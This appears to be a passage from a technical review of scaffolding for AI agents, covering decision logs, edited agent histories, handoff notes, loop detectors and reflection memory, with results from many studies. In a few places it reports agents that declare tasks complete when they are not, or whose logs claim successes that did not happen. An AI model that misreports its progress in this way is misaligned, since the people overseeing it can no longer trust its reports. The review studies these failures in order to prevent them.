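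These programs reached their conclusions by applying explicit rules, so they could record the justifications automatically. A language model's decisions come with no such record, so the model has to describe in words what each decision is based on, and it may leave something out or get it wrong.

### DeepRewind

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to research agents, which search the web, weigh evidence and write reports. Unlike the older systems, it also estimates how risky a decision is before the agent makes it.

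Their scaffold keeps a graph with eight types of node: sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and draft passages. The links between nodes have types too, such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on". When the agent is about to commit to a claim, a second language model predicts how the graph would change. That model can refer to sources and evidence but can't create or alter them. The scaffold then combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1. The first, κ, is how much the commitment would narrow the range of competing hypotheses; λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim; and γ is the cost of redoing the work that would come to depend on it. If TC is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake, the risk is

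*q* = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC)

and the scaffold allows the commitment if *q* is at most 0.35. For example, κ = 0.44, λ = 0.12, γ = 0.31 and TC = 0.5 give a risk of 0.145, so the agent may go ahead. A separate rule blocks any claim that has substantial evidence on both sides and a calculated belief close to 50%.

The formula can pass claims too easily when the agent has barely investigated them. If the agent has found no evidence against a claim, λ is zero. If the model also gives no estimate of TC, the scaffold uses 0.5, and *q* can't exceed 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.33. The claim then passes however weak the evidence for it is. Abaskohi and colleagues found a related error, in which reliable but incomplete evidence made a commitment look safe before the agent had explored the alternatives.

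The scaffold retracts a commitment if strong contradicting evidence from a reliable source appears and the calculated belief in the claim falls below 0.5. It then marks as stale the plan steps and draft passages that depend on the commitment, but keeps any finding with independent support. This partial withdrawal, the same as in the four-node example, requires no further model calls.

The researchers tested DeepRewind with four models on two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each, running every configuration three times. With DeepRewind, the agent's reports contained on average 3.6 percentage points more of the reference findings, and precision rose by 3.1 points. They also report 59.1% fewer premature commitments, meaning those the agent accepted but later evidence in the same run overturned. That figure matches the average of three settings that all used GPT-4o.

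They then switched parts of the system on and off, again with GPT-4o:

| Version | Reference findings recovered (DRBench) | Commitments later overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Without DeepRewind | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Graph recorded | 16.3% | 31.5% |
| Graph and risk estimates recorded, but not acted on | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Rollback without blocking | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking without rollback | 19.0% | 14.5% |
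| Blocking and rollback | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Recording the graph alone made almost no difference, and most of the benefit came from blocking risky commitments. In the record-only version, the graph didn't affect the agent's decisions, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from decision logs, which an agent can read and act on.

DeepRewind's results provide little evidence about needless reversals. Dropping a claim because of strong new evidence is a justified revision, and DeepRewind makes such revisions rarer mainly by having the agent wait. Its risk estimates are also unverified, because the benchmarks contain no correct values to compare them with.

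### When a model sees its own earlier choice

Seeing its earlier choice can affect a model's next one, even if the log gives no reasons. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave them a chance to change their answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described another, fictional model with a stated accuracy, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer hidden.

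Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer if the adviser didn't disagree. On an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and it switched to the other option 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. When the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model, seeing the answer made little difference (33.2% changed with it visible, 31.3% with it hidden).

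The model also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B usually switched in this situation unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser was no better than chance, the model usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. Showing the model its earlier answer cut switching after disagreement from 85.0% to 39.2%.

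A log might therefore steady an agent that overreacts to its latest tool result. But seeing the earlier answer raised the model's confidence with no new evidence, so a log could also make a bad choice harder to correct. The effect could depend on whether the model recognises the log as its own. After compaction, or in a new session, it might treat the entries as another agent's work and be more willing to overrule them. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test this with agents. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick with a visible answer, but all of these models date from early 2025 or before, and a quiz question is much simpler than a long task, so current agents may behave differently.

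### Records that don't match the work

Compaction can leave failed attempts out of an agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the cleaned history no longer matches the state of the work. They froze agents mid-task, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point.

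In one experiment, the agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the correct value for each slot. The experiment started from 319 states in which the agent had entered a wrong value. It changed the history but not the grid, then measured how many of the next few unfinished slots were correct at the end.

| History given to the model | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
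| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but the rewritten one led to worse results than making no edit. The model may have treated the slot as finished and not returned to it, but that would explain only part of the loss, because nearly two-thirds of it came from other slots.

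Much of the note's benefit came from giving the correct value. In a follow-up, the full note improved results by 16.5 percentage points over the original history, and a note with only the correct value improved them by 11.7 points. Identifying the error without correcting it had no clear effect. A log entry that records both the problem ("the cache returned old totals") and the fix ("clear it after each sale") may therefore help more than one that records only the problem.

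However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truth, because the note arrived as a message from the user, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action, and models may give more weight to a user. Most runs also reached their 24-step limit.

The other experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After the agent changed a database, the researchers either kept the change or removed it, and separately made the history show that the change had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of tasks the two models completed.

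| | Change missing from database | Change present in database |
|---|---|---|
| History shows success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| History shows failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

In both columns, the models did better when the history was accurate. This difference was clear in six of the eight models eventually tested.

A false report of failure also caused the agent to repeat changes it had already made. On tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly showed success. The failure message stated that no data had changed, and this wording could account for some of the repeats. Still, a scaffold that writes a log should check it against the files or the database. If an agent has removed the cache, a summary that still lists it as installed could be worse than a messy history that shows both the installation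 and the removal.

### Taking over unfinished work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much one agent's notes help another that takes over its task. They interrupted an agent running a Qwen model at 181 points while it was working on 75 software bugs, and had another agent continue from the same code. They tested three models as successors. Each successor received either the code alone or the code with the full history, a written summary, or a structured note. The note had fields for changed files, test results, remaining uncertainty and changes that might need undoing.

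Successors with any kind of history took 20–59% fewer steps, counting both actions and tool results, and used 42–63% fewer prompt tokens than those with only the code. The success rate improved less. The full history raised it by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, but the summaries and structured notes improved it by a statistically significant amount only for Devstral, which fixed the fewest bugs when given only the code. The token savings also don't account for the tokens used to write the notes.

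At 61 of the interruption points, the earlier agent had already fixed the bug, so the successor only had to leave the fix intact. Devstral spoiled 14 of these fixes when it had only the code and one when it also had a summary. With the summary, Qwen's count fell from seven to five and Gemma's from three to one. These results are fairly direct evidence that a written record can protect finished work, though they aren't exact counts of reversals, because a successor can also break a fix by adding something new.

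The 31 handoffs that came just after the agent had responded to a failed test were especially difficult, because the code didn't show what had failed or why the agent had changed it. Devstral fixed six of the bugs with only the code and 12 with a summary, but Gemma fixed 12 with only the code and 10 with a summary. When KC and Budathoki read individual runs, they found notes that left out an important command or warning, and successors that trusted a mistaken interpretation. The full history avoids such omissions, but it made the median first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with roughly 10,000 for either kind of note.

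None of these experiments compares a log that gives reasons with an otherwise identical log that doesn't. The handoff notes mix actions, test results and advice, so any of these could account for the benefit. Pakhomov and colleagues' frozen-state method would be a good way to test whether reasons help. Researchers could stop the agent just after it removes the cache and let it continue from that point many times, with half the runs reading "removed the cache" and half reading "removed the cache because it returned old totals after a sale". They could then count how often each group adds the cache back.

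## How do loop detectors work, and which loops do they miss?

A decision log helps only if the model reads the entry and acts on it. A loop detector leaves the checking to the scaffold, which records the run, compares each new action or state with earlier ones, and intervenes when it finds a match. Compaction can't erase this record because it is stored outside the model's context. Designs differ mainly in what they treat as a match.

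### Step limits

The simplest safeguard is a step cap, which most frameworks for building agents offer. It ends a run after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent is repeating itself, so it has to be high enough for the longest legitimate run. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 300 steps per task, enough for an agent to add and remove the same cache dozens of times.

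Developers also forget the cap or put it in the wrong place. In their study of unbounded loops, Hou and colleagues looked for both mistakes with IAL-Scan, which reads an agent's source code without running it. The tool translates code written for eight frameworks into a common form, then builds a graph of how model calls, tool calls and changes to stored data lead to one another. A cycle in the graph is a possible loop. IAL-Scan keeps a cycle if it can go on calling models or tools, or adding to the stored data, and no effective limit covers it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output. A cap on an inner loop doesn't count either if an outer loop can keep restarting it.

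This analysis produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 helped to discard likely false positives, which left 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those by hand. The most common faults were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16), and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). In an assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. A confirmed fault means that the code permits an endless loop, even if one has never occurred. Checking the reported faults doesn't show how many the scan missed.

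### Matching repeated calls

A scaffold can catch some loops long before the cap by comparing tool calls. Fan and colleagues' scaffold counts consecutive calls to the same tool with the same arguments. After five, it adds a one-time reminder to change approach. If eight identical calls in a row fail, it ends the run. The researchers kept this detector the same in all their tests, so its effect is unknown.

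One different call in between resets the count, so an agent that alternates between two calls never triggers this detector. Searching a longer stretch of the run solves that problem. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, a programming agent whose scaffold checks the last 20 calls. It computes a fingerprint of each call by passing the tool's name and arguments through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. Identical calls get identical codes. If *f*ᵢ is the fingerprint of call *i*, the detector intervenes at call *t* when some fingerprint *f* satisfies

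#{*i* : *t* − 19 ≤ *i* ≤ *t* and *f*ᵢ = *f*} ≥ 3

This means the same call has appeared at least three times among the latest 20. Bui added the check after seeing agents get stuck repeating the same call, such as reading a file that didn't exist.

This method misses a loop if the arguments change slightly between calls. In *Feedback That Backfires*, a scaffold banned an exact call, and the model wrote the same call with extra text. That text would also have changed the call's fingerprint.

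Neither of these detectors considers whether the repeated call returned the same thing. *DeLoop* (2026) uses a definition that does. If κ(*a*ₜ) is the call at step *t* with differences in formatting removed, and *o*ₜ is its result, then step *t* is a repeat when

(κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ) = (κ(*a*ᵢ), *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*

In one example, an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it finds as visited, so it gets the same coordinates each time.

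### Near matches and short cycles

An agent that operates a computer with a mouse can repeat an action without making an identical call, by clicking a few pixels away. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) handles this with rules that compare each proposed action with the previous five. The rules flag a third click in nearly the same place, a third scroll or wait, and a third identical key press or text entry. They also flag a repeated type of action if the model's last two written responses were identical. To find cycles, the detector checks whether the last eight actions plus the proposed one end in a repeating pattern of two to four actions, such as click, scroll, click, scroll.

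Before intervening on a flag, the scaffold prompts the same model to judge whether the agent is stuck. The prompt includes the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps, but omits which rule fired to avoid influencing the answer. This second check should prevent many interventions on legitimate repeats, but it depends on the model's judgement of its own progress, which Lee and Choi describe as often unreliable in the small models they used.

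### The same action in the same state

Repeating an action can make sense if the situation has changed. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, therefore count combinations of action and state. Their system, LoopRoute, plays text games in which the agent picks from a list of allowed actions. It describes the state with a key made from fields such as the agent's location, what it is carrying, and the actions available. The key leaves out the step number and the history, which change even in a loop. If *N*(*k*, *a*) is the number of times the agent has taken action *a* in state *k*, LoopRoute intercepts a new proposal of that action when

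*N*(*k*, *a*) ≥ 2

In one household game, the agent has to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It puts the tomato in without cooling it, then keeps opening, closing and examining the microwave. LoopRoute intercepts the agent's third attempt to examine the closed microwave.

States are easy to define in a game like this, but harder to define in a programming project, which includes files, test results, stored data and running processes. If the key used to compare states includes a log file that grows at every step, no state ever recurs, and if the key omits something important, the detector treats different situations as the same state.

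### The cache example under three detectors

Suppose the agent edits a file by quoting an old passage and giving its replacement. When it adds the cache a second time, it quotes more of the surrounding code, so the two edit calls differ even though they produce the same file. The table shows how three detectors handle the sequence: OpenDev's fingerprints, *DeLoop*'s matching of calls and results, and a hash of the file's contents. A is the file without the cache, and B is the file with it.

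| Step | Call and result | Call fingerprint | Call and result together | File contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure load time: 480 ms | first | new | A |
| 2 | Add the cache: done | first | new | B |
| 3 | Run tests: one fails | first | new | B |
| 4 | Remove the cache: done | first | new | A again |
| 5 | Run tests: all pass | second | new | A |
| 6 | Measure load time: 480 ms | second | repeat | A |
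| 7 | Add the cache, quoting more code: done | first | new | B again |
| 8 | Run tests: one fails | third, so it intervenes | repeat | B |

The fingerprints miss the second addition of the cache. The detector intervenes at step 8, but only because the agent is running its tests for the third time. The same thing would happen if the agent had just written a correct cache and wanted to test it. OpenDev skips the call that triggers the detector, so the agent wouldn't see the test result.

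A detector that matches both calls and results flags the second measurement, just before the mistake. But load times vary slightly between runs, and if the second measurement were 483 milliseconds, the results would not match. Test programs often print how long they took, which would also prevent a match at step 8.

Only the file hash detects the second addition itself. None of the detectors described so far compares file contents this way, but Fan and colleagues' scaffold already hashes files to detect outside changes, so adding the comparison would take little work. The hash also flags the justified reversal at step 4. To distinguish it from the needless one at step 7, the detector would have to determine whether the agent had learned anything relevant since its previous change. Ignoring the first return to an old version would work here, but only because the justified reversal came first.

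The hash also fails if the agent uses a different name for one variable the second time. CANDID's looser matching wouldn't catch the loop either, because it looks for cycles of at most four actions and the agent takes five before it adds the cache again. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their detector may miss long or irregular cycles. If LoopRoute recognised all three additions of the cache as the same action, its threshold would allow the first two and stop the third, 36 minutes into the task.

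To recognise the same idea in different code, a loop detector needs some measure of similarity in meaning. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) moves in this direction with ToolPulse, which supplements fixed rules with measures of how similar recent interactions are. It can therefore detect approximate repetition, but may mistake a new attempt for an old one.

### False alarms

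An agent that starts a long software build may check every minute whether it has finished. These checks are identical calls, so OpenDev's detector interrupts the third one. *DeLoop*'s definition counts them as repeats only if the result also stays the same. A change from 40% to 60% complete would therefore prevent a match, but a build that returns "still running" each time would count as a loop, even though the agent should be waiting. A developer can avoid the problem by exempting status checks, or by providing a tool that returns only when the build is done.

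More sensitive loop detection doesn't always help. Lee and Choi tested different settings on OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a real desktop. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 32.8% of the tasks with no detector, 34.8% with a detector that required three repeats, and 33.0% with one that required only two. Lee and Choi suspect that the more sensitive setting caused false alarms that interrupted useful repetition.

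Lee and Choi's tests don't show that treating nearby clicks as the same click is worthwhile. The success rate was highest, at 36.9%, when the detector required clicks to be in exactly the same place. That figure comes from three runs, and Lee and Choi think such differences between settings may be due to chance.

How often a repeat is harmless also depends on the task. Yu and colleagues studied Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions without writing out any reasoning. Working alone, Jev took some action at least three times in the same state in 44 of 134 household tasks, and still completed 14 of those 44. In a game about navigating with a map, it did so in 64 of 100 tasks and completed only three of those 64. A detector that flagged these repeats would therefore raise many more unnecessary alarms in the household tasks.

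### Warnings

The easiest response to a detected loop is to tell the model about it. Yang and colleagues tested this with three models running in SWE-agent on 90 software bugs in Python, C++ and Java. Across 1,350 runs, they compared no help with four kinds of help, from brief reminders to advice from another model. When the detector ToolPulse correctly identified a long unproductive sequence, the agent substantively changed its approach 61.6–90.9% of the time, depending on the setting. Overall, agents responded most often to brief reminders. However, they fixed about as many bugs with help as without it.

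*RADAgent* (2026) reports more success in a system that processes DNA-sequencing data. When the model repeated a tool call, the scaffold instructed it to write a summary instead. The scaffold intervened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. The model looped because it failed to detect that it had finished, so it only had to stop. An agent stuck on a bug needs a better idea, which a warning doesn't supply.

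Small models may not change their next action after feedback. When Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B seemed to be in a loop, Lee and Choi gave it written feedback, but it repeated the exact action 61.5% of the time. It went on to fail 92.8% of the time, though loops are more likely on tasks the model would have failed anyway.

OpenDev enforces its warning. At the third identical call, the scaffold warns the model and skips the call. If the model tries it again, the scaffold pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Permission covers one more call. If the user refuses, the scaffold adds guidance to the context and lets the agent continue. Bui's pseudocode omits the warning and asks the user immediately. Bui reasons that a model can ignore text but can't continue past a halt. But a long unattended run may have nobody to answer the question.

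### Choosing a different action

When CANDID detects a loop, its scaffold has the model propose four possible next actions, removes any that match the loop, and lets the model choose among the rest. In one case, the agent kept pasting from an empty clipboard, and one alternative was to type the web address directly.

Lee and Choi tested CANDID on 361 OSWorld tasks with three models, averaging five runs per condition. The results are limited evidence about loops, because CANDID also has a check against ending a task too early. When the model declares the task complete, this check samples several possible next actions and accepts the declaration only if they all agree.

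| Model | Parts of CANDID in use | 50-step limit | 100-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Loop recovery and completion check | 35.3% → 38.8% | 35.4% → 39.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Completion check | 27.2% → 31.1% | 26.1% → 30.6% |

Only the first row isolates the effect of loop recovery, and its gain is about seven tasks out of 361. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, so the two-point gain is modest and somewhat uncertain. Lee and Choi didn't use loop recovery with OpenCUA-7B, so it can't have caused that model's improvement.

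With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, loop recovery alone made loops less common but exposed another weakness, as the agent more often declared tasks complete when they weren't. Generating alternatives at every step lowered the success rate to 23.5%, from 35.3% for the model alone.

### Calling in a stronger model

In LoopRoute, Jev normally chooses the actions. When the detector finds a loop, a full language model takes over for up to two actions, then returns control to Jev. Yu and colleagues compared this with two ways of blocking repeats without the full model. One replaced the repeated action with Jev's next-highest choice, and the other removed repeated actions from the list and had Jev choose again. The table gives the share of tasks completed within 100 actions.

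| Who chooses the actions | Household tasks (134) | Map navigation (100) | Cooking game (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Jev, with repeats replaced by its next choice | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev, asked again without the repeated actions | 82.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash after a loop (LoopRoute) | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash throughout | 94.0% | 98% | 92% |

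Averaged across seven language models, LoopRoute beat Jev alone by 21.0 percentage points on the household tasks, 60.1 on map navigation and 30.1 on cooking. Depending on the game, it also cost an average of 31–71% less than using the language model throughout.

Blocking repeats helped, but much less than bringing in another model, as LoopRoute does. In the map game, Jev alone took 5,462 actions that the detector would have counted as repeats. The two blocking methods reduced this to 42 and 37. LoopRoute left 282, but it completed 97 of the tasks, while each blocking method completed 62. An agent can therefore stop repeating itself and still make no progress, so a drop in repeats is weak evidence that a detector works.

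The timing of the help also seems to matter. With GLM-5.3 as the language model, LoopRoute completed 99 of the map tasks. When GLM-5.3 took over at random moments instead, for about the same total number of actions, the success rate was 74%. In the cooking game, LoopRoute succeeded 86% of the time and the random version 75%. But the random version handed control back after one action, while LoopRoute allowed two in a row, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

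These gains are much larger than CANDID's, probably because LoopRoute can call a far more capable model. A developer whose agent already runs on the strongest available model doesn't have that option. The games also have a fixed list of actions and clearly defined states, which makes loops easier to detect than in a software project.

A scaffold could instead require the agent to write a new plan, though the loop will probably return if the new plan is based on the same false belief. The last resort is to stop the run, which saves money but leaves the task unfinished. Fan and colleagues' scaffold does this after eight identical failures.

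Some mistakes cause failure before any loop begins. In the cooking game, an agent can lose by destroying an ingredient it needs. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 cooking tasks when it chose every action, but LoopRoute with GPT-6 Astra completed 83. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev. The detector could not prevent them because it intervenes only after an action has happened twice.

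## Do written reflections stop an agent from repeating its mistakes?

An agent that loses a cooking game by destroying an ingredient might avoid doing so in the next game if it writes down what went wrong. Reflection memory is meant to prevent repeated mistakes by storing such notes. Each reflection contains a lesson the agent drew from how an attempt turned out, unlike a decision log, which records what the agent chose and why.

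### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that most later systems build on. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a simple rule or another language model. After a failure, a language model reads the score and the record of the attempt, then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The scaffold resets the task, and the agent tries again with this reflection in its context. To save space, the scaffold usually keeps only the last one to three reflections.

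The main test used ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, with GPT-3 choosing the actions. The scaffold ended an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions, or if it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles. Over 12 rounds, the agent that wrote reflections completed 130 of the tasks. A second agent retried under the same rule without writing reflections, and it stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-percentage-point advantage for reflection, which retries alone don't explain because both agents had them.

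Without reflection, many failures happened because the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Reflection eliminated almost all of these failures, which is fairly direct evidence that it can stop a recurring mistake.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether a written reflection adds anything to the raw record of an attempt. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, agents that saw their last attempt and wrote a reflection on it did 8 points better than agents that only saw the attempt. But these agents also learned whether each answer matched the correct one, and agents in practical use seldom have such a reliable signal. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflection did not significantly improve performance.

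The advantage on ALFWorld has since shrunk. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FISRF*, ran the same 134 tasks with newer models and five attempts at each. With Gemini 2.5, a plain agent completed 83.6% of the tasks and Reflexion 85.1%, a difference of two tasks. With GPT-4o, the difference was one task. The newer models completed at least three-quarters of the tasks on their first attempt, so reflection had fewer failures to fix, but it also fixed few of them.

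### Reflecting before the run ends

Reflexion resets the task between attempts, so an agent never has to deal with what its last attempt left behind. But the cache loop happens within a single run, so a reflection written after two hours would come too late.

An agent can also reflect during a run. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version of Reflexion that scores the agent after every action. If the score is zero, the model writes a new plan and adds it to a memory that keeps only the three latest entries. An agent with the cache problem could write its lesson right after the failing test, when it is most useful. But in a run of several hundred steps, three later failures would delete that lesson.

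### What a useful lesson contains

The agent needs a reliable sign that it has failed, and its own judgment is often unreliable. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their frozen states from 1,350 runs, of which agents declared 1,074 finished. In 393 of those 1,074, the grid still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed saving. The confirmation was accurate, but it didn't show that the value was right. Similarly, without the failing test, the agent with the cache would see a load time of 90 milliseconds and might record the faulty version as a success.

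The lesson also has to identify the right cause. In the cache example, the cause is the failure to clear the cache, not the caching itself. Pakhomov and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which models corrected their errors 78.7% of the time with a correct hint, 46.3% with a placebo and 35.6% with no hint. A note may help a little just by prompting the model to look again, but most of the benefit comes from an accurate diagnosis.

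Finally, the lesson should be clear about where it applies.

| Lesson from the failing test | Likely effect on the next attempt |
|---|---|
| "The cache broke a test. Never use a cache." | The report stays at 480 ms |
| "Be more careful with caches." | None, because it names no action |
| "Clear the cached totals whenever someone records a sale. Otherwise the report shows old totals." | The report meets the speed target and passes the tests |

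A more general form of the last lesson, "clear the cache on write", would apply to other programs whose stored data can change. It wouldn't matter for a cached list of country names, because the names rarely change.

An agent can't use a lesson that its scaffold fails to retrieve. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested memory systems on facts that they could recall almost perfectly when asked directly. When a task depended on a fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model's context in only 0.8–12.0% of runs, depending on the memory system and the search method. One system could recall a user's tree-nut allergy on request but still recommended macarons, which contain almonds. A scaffold might likewise miss a relevant lesson about sales totals when the agent is trying to speed up a stock list.

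### ReasoningBank, M-Plan and FISRF

Later systems carry lessons from one task to another. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each finished run succeeded or failed and extracts several short lessons from it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it. For a new task, the scaffold searches for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the model's instructions. The memory starts empty and grows as the agent works through a series of tasks.

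On WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4.

Most of this gain from memory seems to come from successes rather than mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of WebArena's shopping tasks with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures too. The lessons from failures account for 3.2 points of the 10.7-point gain, or about six tasks.

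*M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines lessons from earlier tasks with help during the current one. One model writes a list of milestones from the records of similar tasks, and another adds advice on how to reach them. A third model writes a hint only when the agent gets stuck or attempts an invalid action. The hint includes the current situation, the next milestone, what is missing and a corrected action.

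With Qwen3-32B, M-Plan completed 99.3% of ALFWorld tasks, 56.5% of WebShop tasks and 52.8% of a set of planning puzzles called PDDL. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, it completed 90.8%, 68.2% and 46.1%. ReasoningBank did much worse in the same tests, completing 69.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 23.9% of the puzzles with Qwen3-32B. But Liu and colleagues report no results for an agent without memory, so their comparison doesn't show whether ReasoningBank helped.

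FISRF, designed for robots, adds an outside source of advice. After each attempt, the scaffold calculates how far the agent is from a solution. If *g* is the share of subgoals it completed and *r* the share of necessary objects it reached, the difficulty of correction is

DC = 1 − (*g* + *r*)/2

and the improvement since the previous attempt is

MI = (DC_previous − DC_current) / (1 − DC_previous)

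The agent asks a "mentor" for help if DC is above 0.5 after the first attempt, or if MI is 50% or less after a later one. For example, an agent that completes one of four subgoals and reaches one of two objects has a DC of 0.625, so it asks for help. If it completes two subgoals and reaches both objects on its next attempt, DC falls to 0.25 and MI is 100%, so it continues alone. MI is undefined if the previous attempt achieved nothing, because the formula divides by zero. The mentor is a language model with a fixed collection of knowledge that the researchers extracted beforehand from successful examples.

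FISRF completed 94.8% of ALFWorld tasks with both Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. All three teams also removed parts of their systems to see which ones mattered:

| System, model and tasks | Part removed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash, online shopping | None | 49.7% |
| | Lessons from failures | 46.5% |
| M-Plan, Qwen3-32B, planning puzzles | None | 52.8% |
| | Records of earlier tasks | 42.5% |
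| | Hints during the run | 41.1% |
| FISRF, Gemini 2.5, household tasks | None | 94.8% |
| | Lessons from failures | 88.8% |
| | Mentor | 82.9% |

In M-Plan, hints during the run mattered about as much as everything the system had kept from earlier tasks. That is encouraging for cases like the cache loop, but a scaffold can recognise an invalid action more easily than a mistake like restoring a faulty cache, which is a valid edit. Without its mentor, FISRF did slightly worse than Reflexion with the same model, so its advantage depends on knowledge that the agent didn't work out for itself.

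None of these three studies counts how often an agent repeated a mistake. ReasoningBank measures success and the number of steps. Successful shopping runs shortened from 6.8 steps to 4.7, but the agent may have just taken a more direct route. Liang and colleagues measure something closer to repeated mistakes, which is recovery from failure. With Gemini 2.5, FISRF eventually completed 87.5% of the tasks it had failed at first, compared with 64.3% for Reflexion. The recovery rate still doesn't distinguish an agent that fails four times in the same way from one that makes four different mistakes.

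### When the record of a failure invites a repeat

*Feedback That Backfires* does count repeats, in models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). It also measures whether seeing a failure makes the same call less likely. If *C* is the context before the failure, *a* the failed call, *o* the error message and π the model's probability of writing the call, the "corrective gain" is

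*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

A positive *G* means that the record of the failure discourages a repeat, but *G* was negative for all six models. When the models chose among four calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. About 83% of the effect came from having the call's text in the context, regardless of the response to it, which suggests that the models were mostly copying.

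The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, then worked through 24 simulated office tasks under several scaffolds.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
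| Keep the record but block the exact call | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt was the worst option because it restored the context that had produced the error, and this model always chose its most probable next word. A model that chose with some randomness would repeat itself less. Blocking the call prevented most repeats, but the model solved no more tasks. The instruction clearly raised the success rate but had no clear effect on repeats.

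A reflection for a small model should therefore describe the mistake without quoting it. For example, "clear the totals after each sale" is safer than a copy of the faulty code. This precaution may not matter for stronger models. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 benefited from Pakhomov and colleagues' notes, which named the error outright.

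### How stored mistakes spread

Agents tend to imitate the stored examples they retrieve, which is called experience-following. This helps when the example is good, but if an agent copies an error and the scaffold stores the result, the agent can repeat the error in later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested this with AgentDriver, a driving agent. The agent did well with a fixed memory of correct examples, but when the researchers added errors to that memory, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though the scaffold stored nothing new.

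*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between propagation, where an error affects an agent's behaviour, and reproduction, where it also shapes a new lesson. If an agent reads the mistaken lesson "never use a cache" and leaves a report slow, the error has propagated. If it then records that "the report can't load in under 200 milliseconds", the error has reproduced. Deleting the first lesson would leave the second, which doesn't mention caches, in place.

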